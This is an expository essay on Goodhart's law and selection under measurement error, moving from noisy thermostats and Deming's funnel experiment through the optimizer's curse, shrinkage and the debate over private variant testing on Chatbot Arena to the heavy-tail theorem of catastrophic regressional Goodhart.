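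So in a well-controlled room, much of the remaining deviation comes from measurement error, but the deviation is small. If the sensor in this example is typically off by 1°, the room is typically off by 0.6° after a correction and 0.8° before the next one. Without a thermostat, the room would typically be off by about 16° after 1,000 steps.

### Lowering the gain over time

If nothing disturbs the room, the thermostat can do better still by correcting less and less. Suppose the gain at step t is 1/t. Multiplying the equation for x(t+1) by t gives

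t·x(t+1) = (t − 1)·x(t) − n(t),

and adding up all the steps from the first gives

x(t+1) = −(n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)) / t.

The deviation is the average of all the sensor errors so far, with the sign reversed. Its variance is σ_n²/t, so a sensor that is typically off by 1° brings the room to within about 0.1° of the target after 100 steps and 0.01° after 10,000. Running the governor for longer shrinks the effect of the noise toward zero, which is the opposite of what Worley predicted.

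Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved a much more general result. Suppose somebody wants to find the dose of insecticide that kills half of all mosquitoes, but can test only one mosquito at a time. They lower the dose a little after each death and raise it by the same amount after each survival, making the changes smaller as they go. Each test shows only whether one mosquito died, and that mosquito may be unusually tough or weak. Robbins and Monro showed that a procedure of this kind still converges on the right dose from any starting point, even if nobody knows how mortality depends on the dose.

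The proof requires two conditions on the size of the steps. The sizes must add up to infinity, since otherwise the procedure could stop short of a distant target. Their squares must add up to a finite number, which limits the total variance that noise can contribute. Steps proportional to 1/t meet both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. The proof also assumes that the readings stay within some fixed range, and that their average lies below the desired level on one side of the target and above it on the other.

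A falling gain works badly when conditions keep changing. With disturbances, the variance after many steps is about σ_n²/t + σ_w²·t/3. The first term, from sensor noise, shrinks, but the second, from the disturbances, grows because the thermostat eventually hardly reacts to anything. A real thermostat therefore needs a gain that doesn't fall toward zero, so some sensor noise will always affect the temperature.

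### Biased and drifting sensors

Worley's case is stronger when the sensor's error persists from one reading to the next. If the sensor always reads b degrees too high, the thermostat brings the average reading to the target and the room stays b degrees too cold. No choice of gain avoids this, and a gain that falls as 1/t only makes the room settle more precisely at the wrong temperature. In Kennaway's example, a candle next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder.

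Kennaway writes that control "cannot be any better than the accuracy of that measurement". This is exactly right for a constant bias. But when the noise is independent in each reading, a thermostat with low gain keeps the room closer to the target than any single reading is to the true temperature, because it averages over many readings. A constant bias also does limited harm. A thermometer that reads 2° too high can still bring a room from 10° below the target to 2° below it. After that, the bias accounts for the whole average deviation, but the deviation does not grow.

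The temperature error does grow if the sensor's bias keeps changing. Suppose the bias b(t) moves at each step by a small random amount with standard deviation σ_d. Without fresh noise, the reading is x + b, and it follows the same equation as the temperature did before, with the sensor's drift as one more disturbance. Its variance therefore settles at a fixed value. But the variance of b rises by σ_d² at every step, and since the thermostat holds x + b near zero, the temperature has to move opposite to the bias.

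If the sensor drifts by a typical 0.01° per hour, the room will typically be off by about 1° after 10,000 hours, or fourteen months, and all the while the display will show a temperature close to the target. Even without tampering, the error comes to dominate the true temperature if the governor runs for long enough, as Worley said. The owner could discover the problem only with a second thermometer. Checking the sensor against an accurate thermometer every 100 hours would keep the typical error from drift below about 0.1°.

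Even a drifting sensor may be worth having. If the room's temperature wanders randomly, its variance after t steps is about tσ_w² without a thermostat and tσ_d² with one, so the thermostat helps if the sensor drifts more slowly than the room would. But if the room would have stayed near the right temperature anyway, a thermostat that follows the drifting sensor moves it away from that temperature, and the owner would be better off turning the thermostat off.

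Fresh noise can also build up over time, if the controller measures the disturbances instead of the quantity it is meant to control. Imagine a heating system with no thermometer in the room. It measures each disturbance w(t) with a fresh error m(t), and then cancels what it has measured:

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) − (w(t) + m(t)) = x(t) − m(t).

Nothing corrects the earlier errors, so their variances add up and the room's temperature wanders further from the target. A sailor who works out a ship's position only from its speed and heading has the same problem. Kennaway discusses a similar system, in which a constant error in measuring the disturbance makes the deviation grow in proportion to time. Worley's governor avoids this problem because it measures the quantity it regulates.

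### Friedman's thermostat

Successful control can make a statistical regularity collapse, as in Goodhart's original law, even when nothing has gone wrong. Economists call this idea Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Friedman compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to that of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat.

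Friedman argued that the Federal Reserve had learned to adjust the money supply to offset changes in output and in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. Velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, and the Federal Reserve held money growth down to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell again, the Federal Reserve let money grow by 7.5% a year. Friedman believed that money affects prices, but somebody who looked only at money and prices would have seen money growth more than double while inflation stayed low, and might have concluded that money has no effect on prices.

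The economist Nick Rowe illustrated the statistical problem with a car, in a blog post that Washington Monthly quoted. A skilled driver keeps a constant speed on a hilly road by pressing the accelerator harder on the way up. A passenger who knows nothing about cars sees the pedal and the slope change while the speed stays the same, and may decide that neither affects the speed. Any remaining changes in speed come from things the driver could not foresee, such as gusts of wind.

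Peston had already worked out the algebra in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (1972), and he credited the economists Kareken and Solow with an earlier version of the point. In his model, a government adjusts its spending in response to the latest output figure. Under the best rule, the correlation between spending and the next period's output is zero. Under other rules it can be positive or negative, whether the policy steadies the economy or makes it less stable, so the correlation doesn't show whether the policy works.

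Kennaway simulated a controller with a perfect sensor for 1,000 seconds. It reduced the variation caused by outside disturbances by a factor of about 23. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, which it did not measure, and only 0.002 with the quantity it was controlling. Kennaway then supposed that an observer could measure 90% of the variance of the disturbance. The output plus the whole disturbance equals the controlled quantity exactly, but the output plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled quantity, because the unmeasured part varied far more than that quantity did.

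The same thing happens to the correlation between a thermostat's readings and the true temperature. Across a range of cold and warm rooms, an ordinary thermometer's readings follow the temperature closely. In a room the thermostat controls, with fresh sensor noise in each reading and no disturbances, the correlation is √(g/2), or only 0.22 at a gain of 0.1. The thermometer is no less accurate, but the temperature now varies so little that most of the variation in the readings is noise. Somebody who took a weak correlation as proof of Goodhart's law would conclude that the thermostat had failed, even though the room was closer to its target than before.

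In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies points out that a thermostat both measures temperature and targets it, yet temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Davies concludes that people should target what they care about, not something merely correlated with it. In a follow-up, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that measuring the right thing inaccurately is a different problem from Goodhart's law.

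In one of Davies's examples, the number of smallpox cases is a good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease. A reader of the follow-up objected that officials can count only the cases that somebody detects and reports, and that they could lower this number by testing less. The objection is fair, since almost every measure of the right thing depends on instruments and people. The thermostat is a favourable case because it can change its reading only by heating or cooling the air around the sensor.

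### Deming's funnel experiment

W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, used a funnel and a marble to warn managers against needless corrections, which Deming called tampering. Somebody drops the marble through the funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it, and the marble rolls a random distance before it stops. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, describe four rules for moving the funnel after each drop. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces a worked example by Deming, in which all four rules face the same fifteen random rolls. In the table, σ² is the variance of a single roll, and the typical miss is the root mean square distance from the target:

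| Rule | Where the funnel goes next | Variance after many drops | Typical miss in Deming's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays over the target | σ² | 2.8 |
| 2 | From its current position, it moves by the size of the last miss in the opposite direction | 2σ² | 4.5 |
| 3 | It moves to the point exactly opposite the last miss, on the other side of the target | about tσ² | 9.2 |
| 4 | It moves over the spot where the marble last stopped | about tσ² | 4.2 |

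Under Rule 2, the correction cancels the funnel's old position and leaves the funnel at −e(t), where e(t) is the last roll. The next marble stops at e(t+1) − e(t), which has twice the variance of a single roll. Under Rule 4, each marble starts from where the last one stopped, so the rolls add up to a random walk. Rule 3 gives the same kind of walk, except that the marble switches sides after every drop. Under Rules 3 and 4, the typical distance from the target grows only with the square root of the number of drops, although Georgantzas and Orsini say that the system "explodes" under Rule 3. In Deming's example, the marble under Rule 3 was 16 units from the target on the seventh drop and back on the target by the fifteenth.

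Correcting the funnel's noisy results makes them worse, which seems to support Worley, but the noise is in the process, not the sensor. Observers can see exactly where the marble stops, and its roll adds error whether or not they react to it, whereas a thermostat's false reading affects the room only if the thermostat acts on it. Otherwise, Rule 2 is the thermostat equation with a gain of 1 and the funnel's position in place of the temperature. For a gain of g, the variance of the marble's position is 2σ²/(2 − g). A gain of 0.1 raises it by only 5% compared with leaving the funnel alone, and would also correct a funnel that was badly aimed at the start.

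Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, let student volunteers try something similar with a small catapult. When they launched without adjusting it, the spread of distances was 11.1 inches, calculated from the differences between successive shots, as for a quality-control chart. When they could adjust the catapult to hit a target 80 inches away, the spread rose to 28.1 inches, about 2.5 times as wide. Rule 2 would have widened the spread, calculated the same way, by a factor of about 1.7. The students may have overcorrected, or their adjustments may have added variation of their own. Holding the catapult steady and releasing it the same way each time reduced the spread to 8.9 inches.

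Deming's lesson depends on the funnel staying in place between adjustments. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that this is uncommon in continuous process industries, which have used active control with excellent results for decades. Suppose that the funnel's aim also shifts at random between drops, by half as much as a typical roll. The best gain is then 0.39, the same as for the thermostat with disturbances half as large as its sensor errors. With this gain, the variance of the marble's position settles at about 1.6σ², compared with 2.25σ² under Rule 2. Under Rule 1, the variance reaches 2.25σ² after five shifts and keeps growing.

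## Picking the option that looks best

A thermostat can undo most of the harm from a bad reading because it takes another a minute later, but someone who measures many options once and picks the highest score gets no second reading. Picking the highest score also makes the problem worse because it favors options with lucky errors in their scores, which is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart.

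Suppose a mosquito agency tests many control programmes, each in a single small trial. The goal V is how much better a programme is than the average one, and the measured score U is the trial result, which contains an error X. V and X are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. The errors are independent of the goal and of one another.

### How much of a high score is real

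Let k be the goal's share of the variance of the score:

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

The part of the goal that k·U fails to predict is R = V − k·U. Its covariance with the score is

Cov(R, U) = Cov(V, U) − k·Var(U) = σ_V² − k·(σ_V² + σ_X²) = 0.

For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence. R therefore averages zero at every score, which gives

E[V | U = u] = k·u = u·σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

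The fraction k is the same weight that the noisy mosquito counts received under shrinkage. The formula also holds for the winning programme, because the agency uses only the scores to choose, and R is independent of all of them.

Now let σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, so that the trials are twice as noisy as the programmes are different. Then k is one-fifth, and the scores have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 1,000 programmes scores about 7.2. Only about 1.4 of that is real, and the other 5.8 is error. The averages for other numbers of programmes are:

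| Programmes tested | Winning score | Real part | Error | True value of the best programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 4.9 |

Worley was right that most of the winning score is error, but error's share does not grow as the search widens. It is four-fifths with ten programmes and with a million. The commenter was also right that wider searches keep improving results on the goal. The gains shrink, but they would shrink even with perfect trials, because exceptionally good programmes are rare.

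This is a loss of efficiency, but it can be very large. On average the agency gets 45% of the value of the best programme, however many it tests, which matches the correlation of 0.45 between score and goal. With perfect trials, the agency would need to test only eight or nine programmes to find one worth 1.4, and about 40 to find one as good as it would pick from a million using noisy trials.

Better measurement therefore helps far more here than a wider search. If the agency uses its 1,000 trials to test 100 programmes ten times each, the error in each average falls to 0.63 and the winner is worth about 2.1. That is almost as good as testing a million programmes once each. However, repeating trials helps this much only if the errors are independent from one trial to the next.

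These figures are averages, and a single choice can go badly. The best-looking of 1,000 programmes is worse than the average programme about 5% of the time.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that people who follow this advice should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

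The choice itself does no harm in these examples, because all the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their published figures for disappointment were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant noticed, and Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction:

| Gap between options (Δ) | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected |
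|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Disappointment still shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows, but much more slowly than the original paper suggested. When the gap equals the standard deviation of the error, the decision maker usually picks the right option but overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation.

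The curse does not depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Since b is at least as good as a, and a scores at least as high as b,

U_a − V_a ≥ U_a − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The right-hand side is the error in b's score. It averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and measurement error doesn't affect which option is truly best. So the average overestimate on the left can't be negative.

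The curse is weaker when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an option whose estimate is too high. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and the average disappointment is zero. Options can share errors when, for example, an oil company uses one estimate of the oil in the ground to compare several ways of developing the same field.

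Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision maker starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how the true values of such options vary, combines it with each noisy estimate to get a corrected value, the posterior mean, and picks the option with the highest one. If the prior and the description of the noise are right, this removes the disappointment, because the posterior mean is already the option's average true value given all the scores, and the choice depends only on those scores.

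In the mosquito example, the correction multiplies every score by one-fifth. The winner's expected value falls from 7.2 to 1.4, but the order of the programmes stays the same. No other way of choosing from these scores would do better on average. The winner's 1.4 is below the truly best programme's 3.2 because the trials provide too little information.

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). Gelman writes that the naive estimate of what the decisions will achieve is too optimistic, though the decisions themselves are not bad. In Gelman's example, a decision tree, somebody will end up in one of several situations and then choose between two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate in each situation is sensible, but averaging those winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

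An overestimate can still cause a bad decision later. Suppose the winning programme costs the equivalent of 3 units of benefit to run. An agency that believes the score of 7.2 expects a net gain of 4.2, goes ahead, and on average loses about 1.6. It picked the right programme, but it should not have run any of them. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. If builders bid for a contract based on their own cost estimates, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money.

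### When some options are noisier than others

If some options have noisier scores than others, the highest score may be the wrong choice. Each option then has its own weight,

k_i = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_i²),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of its error. The noisiest options produce the most extreme scores, and those scores deserve the least trust.

Suppose that the agency has 500 programmes with careful trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 500 with careless trials, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. The true values vary equally in both groups, with σ_V = 1:

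| | Careful trials | Careless trials |
|---|---|---|
| Weight k | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average top score | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Average true value of the top scorer | 2.7 | 1.0 |

An agency that ranks programmes by raw score will almost always pick one from the careless group and get a real result of about 1.0. If it had never looked at that group, it would have got about 2.7. Searching more widely has made the real result much worse, even without heavy tails or cheating. This is closer to Worley's view than anything equal noise can produce.

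The agency can fix this simply by multiplying each score by its weight. The top scores then become about 2.7 and 1.0, and the agency picks the careful programme. Even with raw scores, the damage does not keep growing, because once the careless programmes win every time, adding more programmes of both kinds slowly raises the winner's true value again.

### Small counties and small schools

Unequal noise is common because samples differ in size. The average of n independent observations has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. The statistician Howard Wainer called this formula *The Most Dangerous Equation* in a 2007 article, because people who did not know it had made many expensive mistakes.

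One of Wainer's examples is a map of kidney cancer in the United States. Both the counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, the South and the West, often right beside each other. Rural counties have few people, so their rates vary widely by chance, and a low rate there is weak evidence that clean air or fresh food prevents the cancer.

Suppose kidney cancer kills five in every 100,000 people a year everywhere. A county of 2,000 people will then average one death in ten years. By chance alone, 37% of such counties will have no deaths in that time, and 26% will have two or more, giving them a measured rate at least double the true one. A county of a million people will average 500 deaths over the same period, and its measured rate will typically be within 5% of the true one. Both ends of a national ranking will therefore consist mostly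 of small counties, even though no county is safer than any other.

Wainer found the same pattern in the small-schools movement. Reformers had noticed that many of the best-performing schools were small, and argued for splitting up large schools. The Gates Foundation was a prominent supporter, and by 2001 it had given about $1.7 billion to education projects. Wainer looked at fifth-grade test scores from 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. If size made no difference, the 50 smallest schools should have included one or two of the 50 top scorers. They included six, but they also included nine of the 50 lowest scorers, which could not appear on the reformers' lists of successful schools.

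Across all the schools, Wainer found no clear link between size and fifth-grade scores, and in the eleventh grade the larger schools did better. In 2005, the Gates Foundation announced that it was moving away from turning large high schools into smaller ones. Wainer's analysis shows that a list of top performers is poor evidence for the advantages of small schools, because small schools would appear on it too often even if size made no difference. The analysis does not rule out such advantages.

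Shrinkage can change which school ranks higher. Suppose that pupils' scores within a school have a standard deviation of 100 points, and that schools' true averages have a standard deviation of 30. A school that tests 25 pupils has a standard error of 20 points in its average, and one that tests 400 has a standard error of 5. If the small school scores 60 points above the overall average and the large one 45, shrinkage reduces these leads to about 42 and 44. The large school therefore has the higher expected true average, although its raw score is 15 points lower.

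### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies face a similar selection problem when choosing which version of a new model to release. Many have used Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score, much like a chess rating, and publishes a leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many variants of a model in private, publish the best one's result and withdraw the rest. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. One model that Meta then made public ranked second on the leaderboard. They also counted ten private variants from Google in the same months, and found none from academic laboratories.

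*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested what this practice can achieve by submitting two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. They did, and a 17-point gap is about what one would expect with intervals of roughly ±21. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The 38-point gap between the different versions is about twice what noise would typically produce, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

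The two sides gave very different estimates of how much private testing inflates a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* summarises its simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes in close matches, chance shifts a score by about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high.

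The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The variants in the simulation differ in quality, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model, while LMArena's figure measures the bias added by selection. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 3,000 votes each, the winner will score about 24 points above the average variant, with 17 points coming from real quality and 7 from luck. With 1,000 votes each, it will score about 30 points above the average, but only 13 of those points will be real. LMArena therefore had a good argument that testing helps companies find their best models. But a company that can test only one variant gets neither the real gain nor the lucky one. When four models are within 17 points of each other, 11 points of luck can also move a model up two or three places.

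LMArena also said that the bias quickly disappears as people cast fresh votes after the release. How quickly depends on how the score weights the old votes. If every vote counts equally, a bias of 11 points from 3,000 private votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1 point after about 30,000. A score based only on the fresh votes would not have this bias.

The rules were also in dispute. The operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. In its longer response, LMArena added that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

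Singh and colleagues had asked the site to ban withdrawals, cap the number of private variants and publish all their scores. The operators adopted milder measures. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list has recorded the models retired from head-to-head voting since June 2025. In its response, LMArena had promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's policy, last updated in April, applies a "preliminary" label more widely, to any score based on votes from before the release, until enough fresh votes arrive (Arena, 2026). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that companies can still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw a model before its release. Readers can see from the "preliminary" label that a score may be lucky,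 but not how many variants a company tried.

Some advantages remain however many new votes are collected. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on data from the site and improved their results on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the figure does not carry over to the live leaderboard. But if training on such data teaches a model to please this site's voters without making it more useful elsewhere, its score will stay high when the same people vote again.

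### Measuring the winner again

If the mosquito agency repeats the trial of its winning programme, the new score will average 1.4, the true value, rather than 7.2, because the winner's lucky error does not recur. The agency must leave out the old score, since the average of the two would be about 4.3, three times the true value. Each repeat also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 2, so the agency needs many repeats to get a reliable figure.

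The agency can use the new figure to judge the programme it chose, and may decide not to run it, but the figure does not show which of the other 999 programmes was better. To improve the choice, the agency has to measure several leading candidates again. If it gives each of the top ten programmes ten more trials and picks the one with the best new average, the real result rises from 1.4 to about 2.3. This takes only 100 extra trials and gains more than testing a million programmes once each would have. The curse returns in a milder form, since the best new average is too high by about 0.6. A final test of the chosen programme, or shrinkage, would correct that.

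To reduce a fixed error, the agency needs new sites or a different way of counting, because further trials with the same traps in the same places will repeat the error.

Shrinkage needs no further trials, but it needs a prior. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker is supposed to get the necessary distributions. With 1,000 programmes, the agency can estimate them by repeating some trials, as it did with the counties, but with only three it largely has to guess.

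The agency will again be disappointed if it overestimates σ_V. Suppose it assumes σ_V = 1 when the true value is 0.5, with σ_X = 2 as before. The top score among 1,000 programmes is then about 6.7, which the agency shrinks to 1.3, but the programme is worth only 0.4. The agency has still picked the right programme, because the noise is equally large for every programme.

With unequal noise, a wrong prior can also lead to the wrong choice. In the example with careful and careless trials, if the agency assumes σ_V = 3 when the true figure is 1, it shrinks the top careless score only from 9.6 to 4.8. The top careful score falls from 3.4 to 3.3. The agency therefore picks the careless programme and gets about 1.0 instead of 2.7, the same result as with no correction.

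Distrusting every noisy option can also be a mistake. Programmes with poor trials may be new and unusual, and their true values may vary more than those of familiar ones. If the true values in the careless group had a standard deviation of 3, its top score would average about 12.9, and half of that would be true value. The agency would then lose a great deal by staying with the careful group. The weights also assume that errors are normal, so that very large ones are extremely rare. If very large errors are more common than that, picking the highest score will tend to select them.

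## When large errors are not rare enough

Real surveys can contain cruder errors than a normal distribution allows for, such as an extra digit or a mix-up between two programmes. Suppose the mosquito agency's trials are perfect apart from such blunders. The goal V has a standard normal distribution across programmes. The score equals the goal for 99% of programmes, and a blunder adds 10 to the score for a random 1%.

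The agency shortlists every programme that scores above a threshold t and runs one of them at random. Let φ be the standard normal density and Q(t) the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The average goal on the shortlist is then

E[V | U > t] = (0.99·φ(t) + 0.01·φ(t − 10)) / (0.99·Q(t) + 0.01·Q(t − 10)).

| Threshold | Programmes on the shortlist | Share of the shortlist with a blunder | Average goal |
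|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 31% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 88% | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.0% | 100% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 100% | 2.4 |

The best threshold is about 1.7, where the average goal is also about 1.7. If the agency raises the threshold further, it drops blunder-free programmes that are better than the average of those it keeps, while the programmes with blunders stay. Between 4 and 7, almost all the shortlisted programmes have blunders, and the agency does no better than picking programmes at random. Above 10, the average goal rises again, because a programme with a blunder still needs a true value of 2 to score 12.

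This error has a fixed maximum, is independent of the goal and is unaffected by anything the agency does. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71, the same as with a normal error of equal standard deviation. With that normal error, the goal would average about 1.8 when the score is above 3 and 4.1 when the score is above 8. An agency that knew only the correlation could not tell which of the two errors it had.

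If the agency runs only the highest scorer instead, the dip is shallower, because programmes with blunders then compete with one another. The winner's true value averages 1.5 with 30 programmes, 0.8 with 200, 1.5 with 1,000 and 3.9 with a million. Blunders of +100 would give the same figures. The result depends on how rare blunders are relative to the number of programmes. If they affect one programme in a million, the highest scorer has a true value of about 4.0 among 100,000 programmes, but only about 1.0 among three million. A check of a few thousand programmes would probably not reveal the problem.

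### Where a very high score comes from

The goal recovers in this example because a blunder never adds more than 10. A heavy-tailed error has no such ceiling. The reasoning in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from a high score t and looks at how it is likely to divide between goal and error. If the two are independent, the probability of a split into v and t − v is proportional to the product of their densities,

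f_V(v) · f_X(t − v).

When the goal and the error are both standard normal, an even split of their total is by far the most likely. A total of 8 is about nine million times as likely to be 4 + 4 as 0 + 8. When both tails are exponential, the joint density of a goal value v and an error t − v is e^(−v) · e^(−(t − v)) = e^(−t), so every split of the total t is equally likely. When both densities fall as 1/x⁴, uneven splits are more likely, and a total of 20 is about 770 times as likely to be 1 + 19 as 10 + 10. With heavy tails, a very high score is therefore almost all goal or almost all error. If the error has the clearly heavier tail, the larger part is almost always the error.

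This changes how much to believe a striking result. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) began with 2,000 simulated points whose true values and errors were both normal with standard deviation 1. The best guess of a true value is then half the measured one, which is ordinary shrinkage. The post also covers the case that interested Thomas and Kwa, in which the best guess first rises with the measured value and later falls. The blunder example is an extreme version of this case, since a programme that scores 5 is almost certainly worth 5, but one that scores 8 is almost certainly worth −2.

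A fixed shrinkage factor cannot correct for that, because it would leave the programmes in the same order. The agency needs to know which true values are possible. A comment under *How much do you believe your results?* makes a similar point about speculative charity projects with enormous estimated benefits, whose supporters need arguments that benefits of that size are plausible.

### The heavy-tail theorem

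Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved when a heavy-tailed error takes over completely. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. They also need two conditions on the tails:

- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors of this kind, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows. A huge total then nearly always comes from one huge error, and either of the two could be the culprit. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify.
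- The goal's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor. For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so the best-scoring options end up no better on average than random ones. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart.

A small case shows the whole course. Let the goal be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error exceed x with probability (0.1/x)³ for every x above 0.1. An option with goal v then scores above t with probability (0.1/(t − v))³. For thresholds of 1.1 or more, averaging over v from 0 to 1 gives

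E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v(t − v)⁻³ dv / ∫ (t − v)⁻³ dv = t / (2t − 1).

| Threshold | Options above it | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |
| no limit | – | 0.50 |

The measure looks excellent in ordinary use, with a correlation of 0.96 between score and goal. But the average goal value of the options kept peaks when one keeps about the top 7% by score. As selection gets stricter than that, the average falls towards 0.5, the value for a random choice.

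Thomas and Kwa's proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, with a boundary h that grows with t but much more slowly. In their illustration t is 25 and h is 4:

- V below −4. The error has to exceed 29 to make up for such a poor option. A very low goal and a very large error rarely occur together, so these cases hardly affect the average.
- V between −4 and 4. The error has to supply almost the whole score, and a heavy tail is so flat at large values that it does so nearly as often for a bad option as for a good one. Selection therefore barely changes the distribution of V within this range.
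- V between 4 and 21. Goal and error are both moderately large, which the first condition makes much rarer than one huge error.
- V above 21. The goal supplies most of the score, which is rare because its tail is lighter. Such options are worth about t each, however, so they would still lift the average if their share fell only as fast as 1/t. For this reason the goal's tail has to be lighter by more than a linear factor.

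As t grows, nearly all the selected options fall in the second range, where the distribution of V looks the same as before selection. This happens mainly because the tail of the error distribution is flat. If the probability of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, an error above 1,010 is only 6% less likely than one above 990. For a standard normal error, by contrast, exceeding 11 is about 600 million times less likely than exceeding 9.

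Thomas and Kwa's second result depends on that steepness. Suppose P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal and bounded errors, and the goal has no upper limit. For any value c, an option worth less than c needs an error above t − c to score above t, while an option worth more than c + 1 needs only an error above t − c − 1. The second becomes overwhelmingly more likely as t grows, so the share of selected options worth less than c approaches zero. Since this holds for every c, the average goal value of the selected options grows without limit. The blunder example meets the condition, and its goal does recover, but only under stronger selection than most agencies would ever apply.

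Exponential errors lie on the border between the two results. If the goal V is standard normal and the error X is exponential with an average of 2, selecting for high scores multiplies the density of V by e^(v/2). This raises the average of V to 0.5, and selecting for even higher scores doesn't raise it further. So "light-tailed" in the second theorem has to mean strictly lighter than exponential.

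### What independence rules out

The goal fell back to the average in these examples but never below it, and independence guarantees this. If the error is x, selecting scores of at least t means selecting options with V ≥ t − x. This removes only the lowest values of V, so it cannot lower the average of V. Since this is true for every x, E[V | U ≥ t] is never below E[V].

The guarantee no longer holds if bad options have larger errors. Suppose blunders occur only in below-average programmes, perhaps because the same careless people run the programme and the count. If blunders still affect 1% of all programmes, a shortlist above 5 has an average goal of about −0.8, which is worse than a random choice, even though the agency has not corrupted anyone.

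El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average goal value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity as selection gets stricter. All the options have negative goal values, and the error has mean zero and the same variance for every option. However, the error's density falls roughly as 1/x⁵ for the best options and closer to 1/x⁴ for terrible ones, so extreme scores come mostly from terrible options. Checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal this problem.

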